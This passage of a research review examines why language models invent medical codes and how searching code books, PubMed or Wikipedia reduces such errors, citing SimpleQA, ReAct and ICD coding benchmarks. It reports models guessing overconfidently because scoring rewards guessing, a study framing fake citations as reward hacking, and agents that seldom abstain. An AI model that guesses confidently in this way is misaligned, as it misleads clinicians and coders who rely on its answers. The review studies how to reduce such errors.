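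The F1 score, which is common in medical coding, also rewards guessing, though less strongly. Suppose again that a model submits eight codes for a note with ten true ones and gets six right, for an F1 of 0.67. Adding a ninth code that is right with probability p gives an expected F1 of 2(6 + p)/(9 + 10), which is higher than 0.67 whenever p is more than one third. In general, another code raises expected F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, so the threshold is lower for weaker systems. Tuning a system for F1 will therefore make it submit many codes that are more likely wrong than right.

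The *Nature* paper illustrates the incentive with results from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered fewer correctly, 16.0%, but only 20.8% wrongly, because it declined to answer most questions. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, it would score −56 per hundred questions, compared with −5 for GPT-5-mini.

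In February 2026 the team also ran an experiment with four models that were then among the strongest: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This check reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, in GPT-5's case from 49% to 42%. With a penalty of one point per error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check, even though it makes the model more reliable.

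When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but still far too little. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. The models were therefore overconfident, and their guessing wasn't just a sensible response to unclear rules.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a second source of the same pressure. In post-training, developers often reward the answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Models used as judges similarly tend to score long answers higher, even when they are wrong.

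None of these experiments used medical codes. The nearest medical evidence is the SNOMED CT setting that required a code for every phrase, but that requirement was an instruction given when the model was used, not part of the scoring that shaped its training.

### Replies to the guessing account

Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, and the main objection in later work is that they do not show how much each contributes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes separating the two by experiment, using questions about obscure but real things and questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to retrieve the fact in both cases, but the honest response differs. The distinction matters for medical coding because giving the model the code list should solve most of the problem if the main cause is missing knowledge,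 but a model that mainly errs out of a habit of guessing will still choose a code from the list when none fits.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the incentive to guess depends on the type of question. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guesses are right a quarter of the time, so guessing always scores better than declining. On an open question, guessing raises the expected score only if the model has some relevant information. A random guess at a severity tier is right fairly often, while a random guess among 70,000 ICD-10-CM codes is almost certainly wrong. In practice, a model nearly always has some information about a diagnosis, so accuracy scoring still favors answering, but the expected gain can be very small.

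A more theoretical reservation is about what counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) examines the earlier model by Kalai and Vempala, from which the theorem on facts seen once derives. In that model, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce, so a system trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it states something that is not in Wikipedia. The 2025 paper instead uses a set of valid statements, but it assumes that the training text contains only those. Medical text breaks this assumption, because old documents contain codes that have since been withdrawn. A model that repeats one is reproducing its training data accurately. Kalai and colleagues note that errors in the training text should only raise the error rate.

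The team rejects the idea that hallucination is inevitable, which readers have also taken the theorems to mean. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that models can avoid it by abstaining when uncertain. The paper itself gives the trivial example of a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". For medical codes, such a program would be a lookup table, which would never invent a code but would have to abstain whenever a doctor's wording was not in the table.

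### Failing to recognise ignorance

A model can abstain at the right moment only if it has an internal signal that separates what it can recall from what it can't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

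The team then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown entities. Some were active almost exclusively on one group, regardless of the type of entity. The best "known" feature was active on Michael Jordan and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the best "unknown" feature was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine".

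These features affect whether the model answers. The researchers asked the smaller Gemma 2 chat model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature had a weaker effect on the number of refusals, but it could cause a hallucination. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when the "known" feature was strengthened. The "unknown" feature seems to work by weakening the parts of the network that fetch facts about the entity. The effects were similar but smaller in the larger Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1.

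*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced the steps between input and output in Claude 3.5 Haiku and described a related mechanism. The model declines to answer by default, and features for familiar names switch that default off. A hallucination can occur when a name is familiar enough to switch it off but the model lacks the fact in question.

A model can also have some information that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before a model wrote its first word, they compared its score for the most likely word to begin an answer with its score for the most likely word to begin a refusal. The answer score minus the refusal score correctly predicted in 97.6% of cases whether the model would answer.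 This difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did hold some information about what they could not answer. It still favored answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

Nguyen and colleagues traced confident wrong labels to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components in the earlier layers make the model more likely to answer, and others in later layers counteract them, often too weakly to change the outcome. A small separate program used the activity of these components to decide whether to answer, and it made this decision 12.2 percentage points more accurately than the model itself. It also reduced needless refusals by a factor of 2.5. This evidence suggests that models fail partly because they don't use information they already contain, which more training text would not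 necessarily fix.

Neither team tested medical terms, but their findings suggest why models invent so many codes for common blood tests. "MCV" is a familiar term that a model can explain. If the "known" signal depends on the term and not on the particular fact, "MCV" would trigger it even when the model has never learned the SNOMED CT code. A rare disease might trigger the "unknown" signal and make the model less likely to guess. This would also help explain why a concept's frequency predicts invented codes so poorly, since a model would be more likely to have learned a familiar term's code but also more likely to guess if it hadn't. Researchers could test the idea on an open model by comparing the "known" signal for terms whose codes it gets right with the signal for equally familiar terms whose codes it invents.

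## How does an agent look up a medical term before it classifies it?

Most medical agents can consult an outside source before they answer. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, reviewed 49 studies and rated about 76% of the systems as having fully working access to external knowledge.

### Reasoning and searching in turns

The two medical agents described below both follow ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", a method that Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). The model first writes a thought, such as a plan or a remark that a paragraph lacks the fact it needs. It then writes an action, and a program returns the result. In the experiments with Wikipedia there were three actions:

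- *Search* returns the first five sentences of the page with a given title. If there is no such page, it suggests five similar titles.
- *Lookup* returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase, like the "find" function in a browser.
- *Finish* ends the loop with an answer.

Yao and colleagues kept the search tool weak so that the model would have to reason about what to look for. They used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and showed it the format in a few worked examples. They tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and on Fever, a classification task in which the model labels a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

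| Method | HotpotQA | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, with written reasoning | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Search, without written reasoning | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Memory, majority of 21 attempts | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct first, then memory | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Memory first, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct scored 4.6 points higher on Fever than a single attempt at reasoning from memory, but 2 points lower on HotpotQA. To find out why, the team read 50 right and 50 wrong HotpotQA answers from each method. Hallucinated facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the wrong answers from memory and none of ReAct's. Among the right answers, 14% of those from memory contained a hallucination, compared with 6% of ReAct's.

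ReAct's failures were more often reasoning errors (47%, against 16% when the model answered from memory). Some of these errors were loops in which the model kept repeating the same thought and search. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. Combining these shares with the overall scores suggests that about 44% of all answers from memory contained a hallucination, compared with about 2% of ReAct's. By these rough figures from small samples, searching removed nearly all of the invented material but left about as many wrong answers. Born and colleagues found much the same when they gave models five candidate codes.

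The best results came from combining memory and search. In one version, the model gave the majority answer from memory if ReAct had not finished within seven steps (five on Fever). In the other, it searched only if no answer came up in at least half of its attempts from memory. Kalai and colleagues later used such disagreement between a model's answers as a reason to abstain rather than search.

The right answers in both tests came from Wikipedia, so the source normally contained what the model needed. That can't be assumed when an agent looks up a rare symptom. The value of alternating between thoughts and actions is also in dispute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced ReAct's gains on planning tasks, such as household chores in a text game, to worked examples that closely resembled the test problems. That critique doesn't cover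 the Wikipedia tests, where the written thoughts added about two points over searching alone.

### One search or several

A model can also use a source without being an agent. The review *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* describes one design in which the model draws on a fixed database. A program typically searches the database once, using the original question, and the model can use only the results of that search.

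In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this simpler design on 7,663 medical questions. Their program fetched 32 passages per question from PubMed abstracts, textbooks, Wikipedia and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. GPT-4's score rose from 39.6% to 70.6% on questions drawn from research papers, but fell from 69.9% to 66.7% on one set of exam questions. The team suggests that helpful passages are harder to find for exam questions. Searching only an unsuitable source can lower scores more. GPT-3.5 answered 74% of a set of yes/no research questions correctly from memory, but only about 60% with passages from StatPearls alone. In a pilot for *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026), the model answered 500 questions from the medical journal JAMA, and it scored lower with every retrieval method that used a set of textbooks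 than it did without retrieval.

An agent can respond to a poor result by searching again. The system in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) answers questions about cancer patients' files. It keeps a running record of the evidence it has found, the information still missing and the conditions for stopping. If the evidence is insufficient, it sends a new query.

Extra searches help more on some questions than on others. *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026) compared an agent with a fixed system on 120 questions. The agent did much better on the 18 questions where it found the key document only in a later search. Over all questions it had no consistent advantage, partly because the fixed system sent several versions of each query at once.

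Later searches also tend to find fewer new documents. *ITER* (2026) examined 26,482 recorded runs of a research agent that received ten documents per search. On average, 7.6 of the ten were new at the second search, but only 3.9 were new from the eighth search on. Rewording queries can also make answers less accurate. In *Fishing for Answers* (2025), an agent did better than a single search on complex questions but slightly worse on simple ones, because its new queries drifted away from what the user had asked. Running the user's own wording alongside the first reworded query raised accuracy on the simple questions by 3.5 percentage points.

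*Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Riccio, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) provides the most direct medical evidence on when to search. It tested GPT-4o-mini on 862 multiple-choice questions that most models get wrong. The model got 23.4% right without retrieval, 23.7% with one search before it began reasoning, and 24.4% with a search after a first attempt. Accuracy was highest, at 26.3%, when a second copy of the model read the first attempt and identified what was missing, so that the search could target that gap. Riccio and colleagues treat differences of about one point with caution, so only this last step is a clear improvement, with about 22 more questions right than the single early search. With live web search on 100 questions, the scores were 36% without retrieval, 41% with an early search and 47% with a search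 targeting the gap.

The same study gives a reason not to let the model alone decide when it needs help. In a related experiment, GPT-4.1-mini could call in another specialist, played by another copy of the model. It did so on only three of 894 questions, although it answered about three quarters of the 894 wrongly. If models are equally bad at judging when they need to search, an agent that searches only when the model signals that it needs to will rarely search.

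### From a term to a severity tier

The agent of Ghasemnejad and colleagues, which sorts HPO terms by severity, avoids this problem by searching for every term. It uses GPT-4o and works in five phases:

1. A program fetches the term's definition, synonyms and place in the hierarchy from the HPO. It also finds the matching entry in MeSH, the vocabulary used for indexing articles in PubMed.
2. The model adds common diagnoses and further synonyms. The program puts these names into five ready-made search templates, which cover genetic causes, inheritance, onset in childhood, prognosis and treatment. After removing duplicates, it has up to 15 queries.
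3. The program searches PubMed, starting with the MeSH entry and keywords for genetic disease. It then widens the search to all the synonyms, and after that drops the keywords. Each search keeps at most ten abstracts.
4. If fewer than five relevant articles turn up, the model names genetic syndromes that often include the feature, and the program repeats the search with those.
5. The model reads the HPO record and the abstracts, eight on average, and chooses one of 16 categories.

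In the last phase, the model first classifies the feature as congenital or acquired. For a congenital feature, it checks the categories in a fixed order and assigns the first that fits. Thirteen categories lead to a tier, and the other three are for terms that get no tier.

The model also judges whether the feature affects quality of life, using five areas from a standard questionnaire for children: physical, emotional, social and school functioning, and physical symptoms. Fixed rules then turn the category and this judgement into a tier:

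| Category | Tier |
|---|---|
| Early death in infancy, childhood or adolescence; intellectual disability | 1 |
| Shortened adult life; impaired mobility; malformed internal organs | 2 |
| Sensory impairment; immunodeficiency or cancer; mental illness; dysmorphic feature | 3 if it affects quality of life, otherwise 4 |
| Infertility | 4 |

The prompt forbids the model from using its own knowledge and requires it to cite either the HPO record or one of the abstracts for every factual claim. A separate step then checks the citations.

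The agent needs more than a definition to classify terms such as orofacial cleft (Tier 3) and thick eyebrow (Tier 4). Both are *dysmorphic features*, meaning visible abnormalities in the shape of the face or body, and the tier of a dysmorphic feature depends on how it affects quality of life. Published studies report feeding difficulties in children with a cleft palate and speech problems in children with clefts. Of the 2,110 dysmorphic features in the HPO list, the agent put 42% in Tier 3 and 58% in Tier 4.

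The rules are slightly inconsistent. According to the methods, every feature in a Tier 2 category counts as affecting quality of life, but the results list 38 of the 2,256 internal malformations (fewer than 2%) as not affecting it, and a supplementary table gives Tier 4 as a possible tier for internal malformations.

This agent has less freedom than the model in the Wikipedia experiments. People wrote the search templates and set both the order in which the search widens and the threshold of five articles. The model contributes synonyms, syndromes and the final judgement. The agent took six steps for 78% of the terms and ten for another 17%, so its route seldom varied. This rigid design helps because a count of articles triggers the extra searches, so they don't depend on the model detecting that it lacks information. Processing cost about ten cents per term, or roughly $1,100 for all 10,652.

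Abstracts help an agent judge how severe a feature is, but they rarely contain code numbers. Agents that must return a code, including the ICD coding agents in the next section, therefore search the label set itself. *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (2025) describes an agent that looks up entries in OMOP, a collection of vocabularies for research on health records. The evaluation counted nonexistent identifiers and real identifiers attached to the wrong name as separate errors. An agent that reads the entry before answering can catch both, since the entry shows the name next to the identifier.

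### What the abstracts added

Ghasemnejad and colleagues tested their agent on 898 HPO terms with expert labels. It chose the right category for 90.4% of them, compared with 73.2% for the same model without abstracts. With abstracts, accuracy on the tier rose from 72.2% to 91.2%, and 97.1% of the agent's answers were within one tier of the expert label.

The model without abstracts still received each term's name, definition, synonyms and any comment from the HPO, which made it harder to beat than a model working from memory alone. It had the same categories and rules, but its instructions replaced references to sources with references to its own clinical knowledge. The gain of 17 percentage points is therefore in addition to any benefit from the HPO entry. The confidence interval runs from 14.5 to 20.0 points, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

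Some of the gain could still have other causes. The agent also retrieved each term's place in the HPO hierarchy, and the description of the other version doesn't mention it receiving this information. The agent had to cite a source for each claim, which may have made its reasoning more careful. No version used a single fixed search, so it is unknown how much the synonyms, widening searches and syndrome names contributed. One PubMed search per term might have produced most of the improvement.

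About two fifths of the agent's remaining errors were dysmorphic features that it labelled as internal malformations (20) or impaired mobility (16). Both categories belong to Tier 2, so the agent placed these visible features in a more severe tier than the experts did. More abstracts might not help, since the difficulty seems to be deciding where one category ends and the next begins.

In an earlier study, Murphy, Schilder and Skene had GPT-4 annotate the whole HPO from memory for nine clinical characteristics, such as blindness. They reported recall of 89 to 100%, which suggested that a model might not need the literature. Ghasemnejad and colleagues point out that the study's reference labels came from the HPO's own hierarchy, and that some test terms share words with the characteristic in question. Matching a term to a characteristic it nearly names is much easier than choosing one of 16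 categories. Recall also doesn't count features that a model wrongly marks as having the characteristic. The two results are therefore compatible, and GPT-4o's lower figure is the better guide to what it can do from memory on this task.

### Weaknesses of the test

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the gain for current models is unknown. A newer model may know more about rare features, so the abstracts would help it less, but it may also make better use of what it reads. Earlier results from Xiong and colleagues don't show which effect is larger. Retrieval raised GPT-4's average by 6.5 points and the weaker GPT-3.5's by 10.9, but it raised the still weaker Llama 2's by only 3.1.

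The way the terms were labelled is a more serious concern for the 90.4% figure. Ghasemnejad, who also designed the agent, proposed a category and tier for each term. Two geneticists on the team then marked each proposal as agree or disagree, and the group settled disagreements by consensus. Reviewers who see a proposed answer may accept a borderline one they would not have chosen themselves. Having the geneticists label the terms without seeing the proposals would have avoided this, and would also have shown how often experts agree with each other. Because the task is so subjective, that rate of agreement is the highest score any agent could be expected to reach.

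The way the terms were chosen could also have made the agent look better than it is. The team counted how often the agent had used each category across the full list, then hand-picked terms to give the test set the same proportions. If the agent overuses a category, the test set will contain too many terms from it. Hand-picking may also favor clear examples over ambiguous ones. A random sample of the 10,652 terms would have avoided both problems.

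These weaknesses affect the absolute score more than the comparison between the two versions, because both versions were tested on the same terms and labels. They could explain part of the 17-point gap only if the labels or the selection of terms favored the agent's answers. That is possible, since the agent's output influenced the test set, but only a strong bias would produce a gap this large.

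The team chose GPT-4o after comparing six models on 14 terms, all of which are also in the test set. This overlap matters little, because even if the agent got all 14 right, removing them would lower its accuracy only from 90.4% to 90.3%. The bigger problem is that 14 terms are too few to show that GPT-4o was the best model available. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each got 13 right at their best settings, and the team chose GPT-4o because it was faster. With so few terms, a difference of one or two answers between models means little.

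The agent classified each term only once, so the results don't show how often it would change its answer on a second run. One author also has a commercial interest as chief executive of 23Strands, a company that licenses the severity framework. But the team has published its code, the expert labels and the output of both versions for every test term, so other geneticists could relabel a random sample and recalculate the scores.

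### Wikipedia as the source

There is little evidence for Wikipedia as a tool for medical classification. The clearest example of such a classifier is in *MedXIAOHE* (2026), a report from the Chinese company ByteDance on a medical model. To organise its training text, the company built a tree of 1.4 million medical entities. Language models placed the entities in the tree and put some in two places, including Klüver-Bucy syndrome, a rare disorder caused by damage to the brain's temporal lobes, which appeared under both neurological disorders and digestive symptoms.

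ByteDance found that models often hallucinated when they resolved conflicts between a term's categories from memory, so it gave the job to a ReAct agent. The agent has to search Google or Wikipedia for the term's exact definition, then apply two rules. A category based on cause or location in the body takes precedence over one based on symptoms, and a more specific category over a broader one. Under the first rule, Klüver-Bucy syndrome belongs with the neurological disorders. The agent records an excerpt from its source, its reasoning and the category to delete, so that a person can check the decision later.

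The description of the agent gives no accuracy figure. ByteDance measured how well the tree covers the concepts in three other collections and found average similarity scores of 0.95 to 0.97. These scores show that the tree contains entries with similar meanings, but those entries could still be in the wrong categories. Even an accuracy figure would not isolate the effect of Wikipedia, since the agent may also use Google.

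Two studies of exam questions offer some indirect evidence that Wikipedia is roughly as useful as textbooks for general medical knowledge, at least for the older and smaller models they tested. In *Variational Open-Domain Question Answering* (2022), a selection of medical Wikipedia articles gave better results on US licensing questions than a set of textbooks did, but scanning errors had made parts of the textbooks unreadable. *To Generate or to Retrieve?* (2024) found textbooks only marginally better than the same selection of articles. However, a classifier often needs to know how two terms are related, and Rayeed and colleagues caution that a drug's article can name a disease without stating its relation to the drug.

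No published experiment appears to compare the same medical classifier with and without Wikipedia. The closest is the Fever test from 2022, but its claims were not specifically medical and the right answers came from Wikipedia itself.

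## How far does looking things up reduce errors?

Looking codes up eliminates nearly all invented codes, but only some of the other errors. In the most direct comparison on whole hospital notes, it cut wrong codes by a fifth to a half, depending on the model. About half of the codes the models submitted after looking them up were still wrong. Results on single terms are much better. The severity agent of Ghasemnejad and colleagues improved by 17 percentage points when it used PubMed abstracts, and in an early test of ICD-10-CM codes, search raised a model's score from 6% to 100%. These results differ mostly because the tests leave different amounts of a coder's work to the model.

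### Single terms

Looking codes up raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 6% to 100% on a very easy test. Kwan, Chen and Cheung gave the model the names of 100 conditions and asked for their ICD-10-CM codes in *Enhancing the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Medical Coding* (June 2024). The model got six right from memory. When a search program fetched the 15 closest codes for each name, the model picked the right one every time. The title of the preprint, *Large Language Models are good medical coders* (2024), is a reply to a Mount Sinai paper from the same year that had called them poor ones. With only 100 terms, a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, and the team points out that real notes are harder.

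In tests like this, most of the accuracy may come from the search itself. De Almeida and colleagues measured the search's contribution on their 437 Brazilian search phrases. A program that took the first search result, without a language model, reached an F1 of 0.80. The best of the 33 models they tested, GPT-4.5, reached 0.87 when it chose from 100 results, so a model added at most 0.07. GPT-4o improved a lot when given search results, but its best score was 0.74, lower than the score from always taking the first result.

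Matching a code exactly is hard even for short phrases. In *Mapping Free-Text Emergency Department Diagnoses to ICD-10 Codes*, Hartka, Alexander and colleagues (2026) compared the codes chosen by doctors and by an embedding search with reference codes that the team had settled on after reviewing disagreements. The doctors matched the full reference code in 76 to 79% of cases and the search in 68%. On the first three characters, the doctors matched in 88 to 90% of cases and the search in 83%, so much of the disagreement was about fine detail for both.

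### Why whole notes are harder

When a test supplies a single term, someone has already decided that the condition matters and has usually named it in words close to the official ones. When the test supplies a discharge note, which runs to thousands of words, the model has to find the conditions itself, leave out those that the doctors ruled out or did not treat, and decide how many codes to give.

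A Mount Sinai study falls between these two extremes because it covered only each patient's main diagnosis. Eyal Klang and colleagues published it in *NEJM AI* in September 2025, and Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* describes the method. Nine models read doctors' notes from 500 emergency visits and first wrote each diagnosis in plain language. A program then found ten similar descriptions in more than a million hospital records and added how often each diagnosis occurred. Finally, the model chose a description and its code.

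Emergency physicians and two AI systems judged the codes without knowing whether a doctor or a model had assigned them. Models did better with the lookup than without it, and in many cases better than the doctors who had coded the visits. AJMC's *Simple Retrieval Step Boosts AI Accuracy in Assigning ICD Codes* (2025) reports that small open models with the lookup came close to large commercial ones. These results are based on the judges' ratings, so they can't be compared directly with F1 scores. All the patients went home from the emergency department, so their visits were probably simpler to code than ward admissions. The lookup also used an unusual source, past records, which show how doctors at these hospitals phrase and code things but can pass on the doctors' mistakes.

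When the task is to find every code, errors build up from step to step. Puts, Zegers and colleagues measured this on Spanish case reports in *Developing an ICD-10 Coding Assistant* (2025). A small trained model first marked the key word of each diagnosis or procedure, such as "cirrhosis". GPT-4 then picked out the full phrase and guessed its official description. A search found the 50 descriptions closest to that guess, and GPT-4 chose from them. F1 fell from 0.51 after GPT-4 picked out the phrases to 0.38 after the search and 0.305 after the final choice. The best system trained on the same collection had reached 0.633.

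The search often missed the right code. In a sample of 25 reports, the right code was missing from the 50 results for 37% of the diagnoses, and for 42% when the program searched with the report's own words instead of GPT-4's guess. The overall score was also low because many procedure codes in the collection are incomplete and have no official description to find. On diagnoses alone, the system's F1 was 0.457, against 0.687 for the best competitor. Puts and colleagues suggest searching the alphabetical index, as human coders do, because code descriptions often use different words than doctors do.

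Code Like Humans, the system by Motzfeldt and colleagues, searches the index. It first quotes passages that might justify a code, and a program finds the ten index terms closest to each passage. The model then picks the terms that fit, checks the resulting codes against the guidelines for their chapters, and resolves conflicts between them. With the largest model tested, the candidates included 62% of the right codes after the first step and 46% at the end, while precision rose from 6% to 36%.

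The first step therefore lost many codes before the model had chosen any. It often overlooked phrases such as "Hx of CVA" (a past stroke) and "quit smoking", and drug names such as warfarin. The index could not help with these because the model never looked them up.

Motzfeldt and colleagues also tested whether a model still needs to search if it can see the valid codes. They put the roughly 1,000 codes that occur in their test notes into the prompt of a 70-billion-parameter model, which reached a micro F1 of 0.28. The same model reached 0.38 when the four steps led it to a few of those codes at a time, and 0.42 when the steps covered all 70,000. Similar but wrong codes in the long list may explain the lower score. In a separate experiment, the model chose almost perfectly when its list held only correct codes, and its F1 fell steadily as the researchers added such codes.

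### The same models with and without the code books

Yock and colleagues made the most direct comparison on whole notes, running the same models on the same discharge summaries with and without tools. With eight of the nine tools, the model can search the alphabetical index and the tables for drugs, tumors and external causes of injury, list the more specific codes under a given code, view a code's full entry, read the guidelines by section, and submit its answer. The ninth suggests codes from a trained classifier, and the team switched it off in the main runs. A *discovery gate* rejects any code that none of the agent's earlier searches returned, so the model cannot submit a code from memory alone.

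One patient had pain in the lower right abdomen, and the discharge diagnosis was "colitis vs. acute uncomplicated appendicitis". Opus 4.6 looked up both conditions in the index and chose K35.80 for the appendicitis because the note did not mention peritonitis, an infection of the abdominal lining. It then opened the guidelines, under which coders should treat both sides of a "vs" as confirmed when the patient has been admitted. It submitted both codes, and both were right. It also submitted a code for sleep apnea, which was in the medical history, but the reference codes did not include it. The session took 14 tool calls and 80 seconds.

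The main test used 150 notes and grouped codes by how often they occur in a large set of earlier notes: up to 100 times (rare), up to 1,000 times (uncommon), or more. A second test used 153 notes with injuries, poisonings or external causes, and its scores cover only codes from the two chapters covering these. The table gives micro F1 scores, including those for Code Like Humans, which follows fixed steps, and PLM-ICD, a conventional classifier trained on notes from the same hospital.

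| System | Rare | Uncommon | Common | Injury, rare | Injury, uncommon | Injury, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, memory | 0.182 | 0.285 | 0.498 | 0.142 | 0.249 | 0.050 |
| Opus 4.6, tools | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 | 0.276 | 0.363 | 0.280 |
| Opus 4.6, fixed steps | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus, memory | 0.153 | 0.314 | 0.566 | 0.110 | 0.130 | 0.038 |
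| Qwen 3.5 Plus, tools | 0.281 | 0.364 | 0.546 | 0.220 | 0.291 | 0.249 |
| PLM-ICD | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 | 0.256 | 0.375 | 0.435 |

On rare codes, the tools roughly doubled F1 for Opus, Qwen and a third model, GLM-5 Turbo. They helped much less with common codes, which the models already handled fairly well without them, and Qwen's score on those fell by less than the margin of error. About 8% of Qwen's sessions with tools ended early because of time limits or other failures, and the software then submitted whatever the model had gathered, which may have lowered Qwen's scores slightly.

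The most useful part of the result is how many wrong codes disappeared, which F1 does not show. That number can be estimated from the published precision and recall, because professional coders had assigned about 2,300 codes to the 150 notes.

| Model | Right codes, memory | Right codes, tools | Wrong codes, memory | Wrong codes, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 950 | 1,060 | 1,750 | 840 |
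| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 1,000 | 980 | 1,430 | 1,030 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 880 | 1,010 | 1,360 | 1,070 |

The tools mainly made the models submit fewer wrong codes. Opus gave about half as many wrong codes and only an eighth more right ones. Qwen found no more right codes than before.

Yock and colleagues never ran the agent without the gate, because they said this would only let hallucinated codes back in. It is therefore unclear how much of this reduction comes from the gate and how much from better choices. The question matters more because of how they scored rare codes. They counted each wrong code in its own frequency band, and an invented code has a frequency of zero, so invented codes presumably count as rare. Part of the large gain on rare codes could come from simply blocking invented codes, which a hospital could also do by checking a model's answers against the code list.

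### Codes that no search found

Looking things up also helps models include codes for injuries that they would otherwise leave out. A patient who breaks a hip in a fall at home may need one code for the fracture, one for the fall and one for the place. Models rarely add the last two from memory. Of the 145 common codes in this test, Opus produced about four without tools and 35 with them.

That still leaves 110 missing. Yock and colleagues found that between 66% (for injuries) and 86% (for causes such as falls) of the codes the agents missed never appeared in their search results. The note often gives no cue for these codes. For example, a coder adds a place code because the guidelines call for it, so an agent that searches only for what the note mentions won't find it. Once an agent had found the right basic code, it almost always completed it correctly, and wrong final characters explain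 at most 3% of the misses.

Instructions can matter as much as tools here. When the team deleted the one-sentence instruction to add external causes, GPT-5.2's F1 on common injury codes fell from 0.32 to 0.09, though it still had every tool. Opus's score hardly changed. The samples are small and the margins of error are wide, but the drop for GPT-5.2 is too large to explain by chance alone.

### Codes looked up and still wrong

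Yock and colleagues tested six models with tools. Opus had the highest precision, but only 56% of its submitted codes were right. For the two weakest models, the figure was 36%. The agent had looked up between 74 and 95% of the wrong codes in the full list before submitting them.

Opus's searches returned about 67,000 codes over the 150 notes, or about 450 per note, and it submitted about 12 per note. The gate would have accepted any of the 450. Reading a code's entry confirms that the code exists and shows its rules, but whether it belongs in the patient's record depends on the note. Correct codes tended to appear earlier in a session than wrong ones, and Yock and colleagues suggest using this order to filter answers afterwards.

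Some of the wrong codes are debatable, like the one for sleep apnea. The reference labels in this collection also include conditions that never appear in the notes. The true precision and recall of all the systems may therefore be somewhat better than their scores.

The primary care test shows the same weakness in a simpler setting. Most of the 33 models kept to valid codes from the search results. The models could leave the answer blank if nothing fitted, but they seldom did, and some assigned a code even to unintelligible text. De Almeida and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by cause. In 49% of them, the search results included a correct code but the model chose another. In 35%, the phrase was too vague to have a correct code. In the remaining 16%, a correct code existed but the search had not found it. A blank would have been the better answer in the last two groups, about half of the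 errors. A perfect search engine would have improved scores by only about 4%.

### Fixed steps or free searching

Whether an agent does better choosing its own searches or following a fixed sequence seems to depend on the model. With Opus 4.6, the fixed steps of Code Like Humans scored higher on ordinary codes in all three frequency bands, including rare codes (0.560 against 0.354). With GPT-5.2, the two designs scored about the same on rare codes, but the agent that chose its own searches did better on common ones (0.538 against 0.436).

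On injury notes, the fixed steps failed almost completely. Yock and colleagues explain that a fixed search cannot bring up the linked codes for cause and place, but this can account for only part of the failure. The system also missed the codes for the injuries themselves, which the notes do describe. Motzfeldt and colleagues had already found that their index search did poorly on injuries even when they gave it the exact phrases experts had marked as evidence.

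PLM-ICD has the best scores on common codes, including common injury codes, even though it looks nothing up. It was trained on notes written and coded at the hospital that supplied the test notes, so its predictions reflect that hospital's coding habits, such as when to add a place code. It had too few examples of rare codes to learn from, and both the agent and the fixed steps scored higher on those codes when they ran on Opus.

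Combining the agent with the classifier had mixed results. When Yock and colleagues gave the agent the classifier's suggestions, Opus mainly checked them, searched the index less and did worse on rare codes. GPT-5.2, which had found fewer rare codes on its own, improved.

### Training the codes into the model

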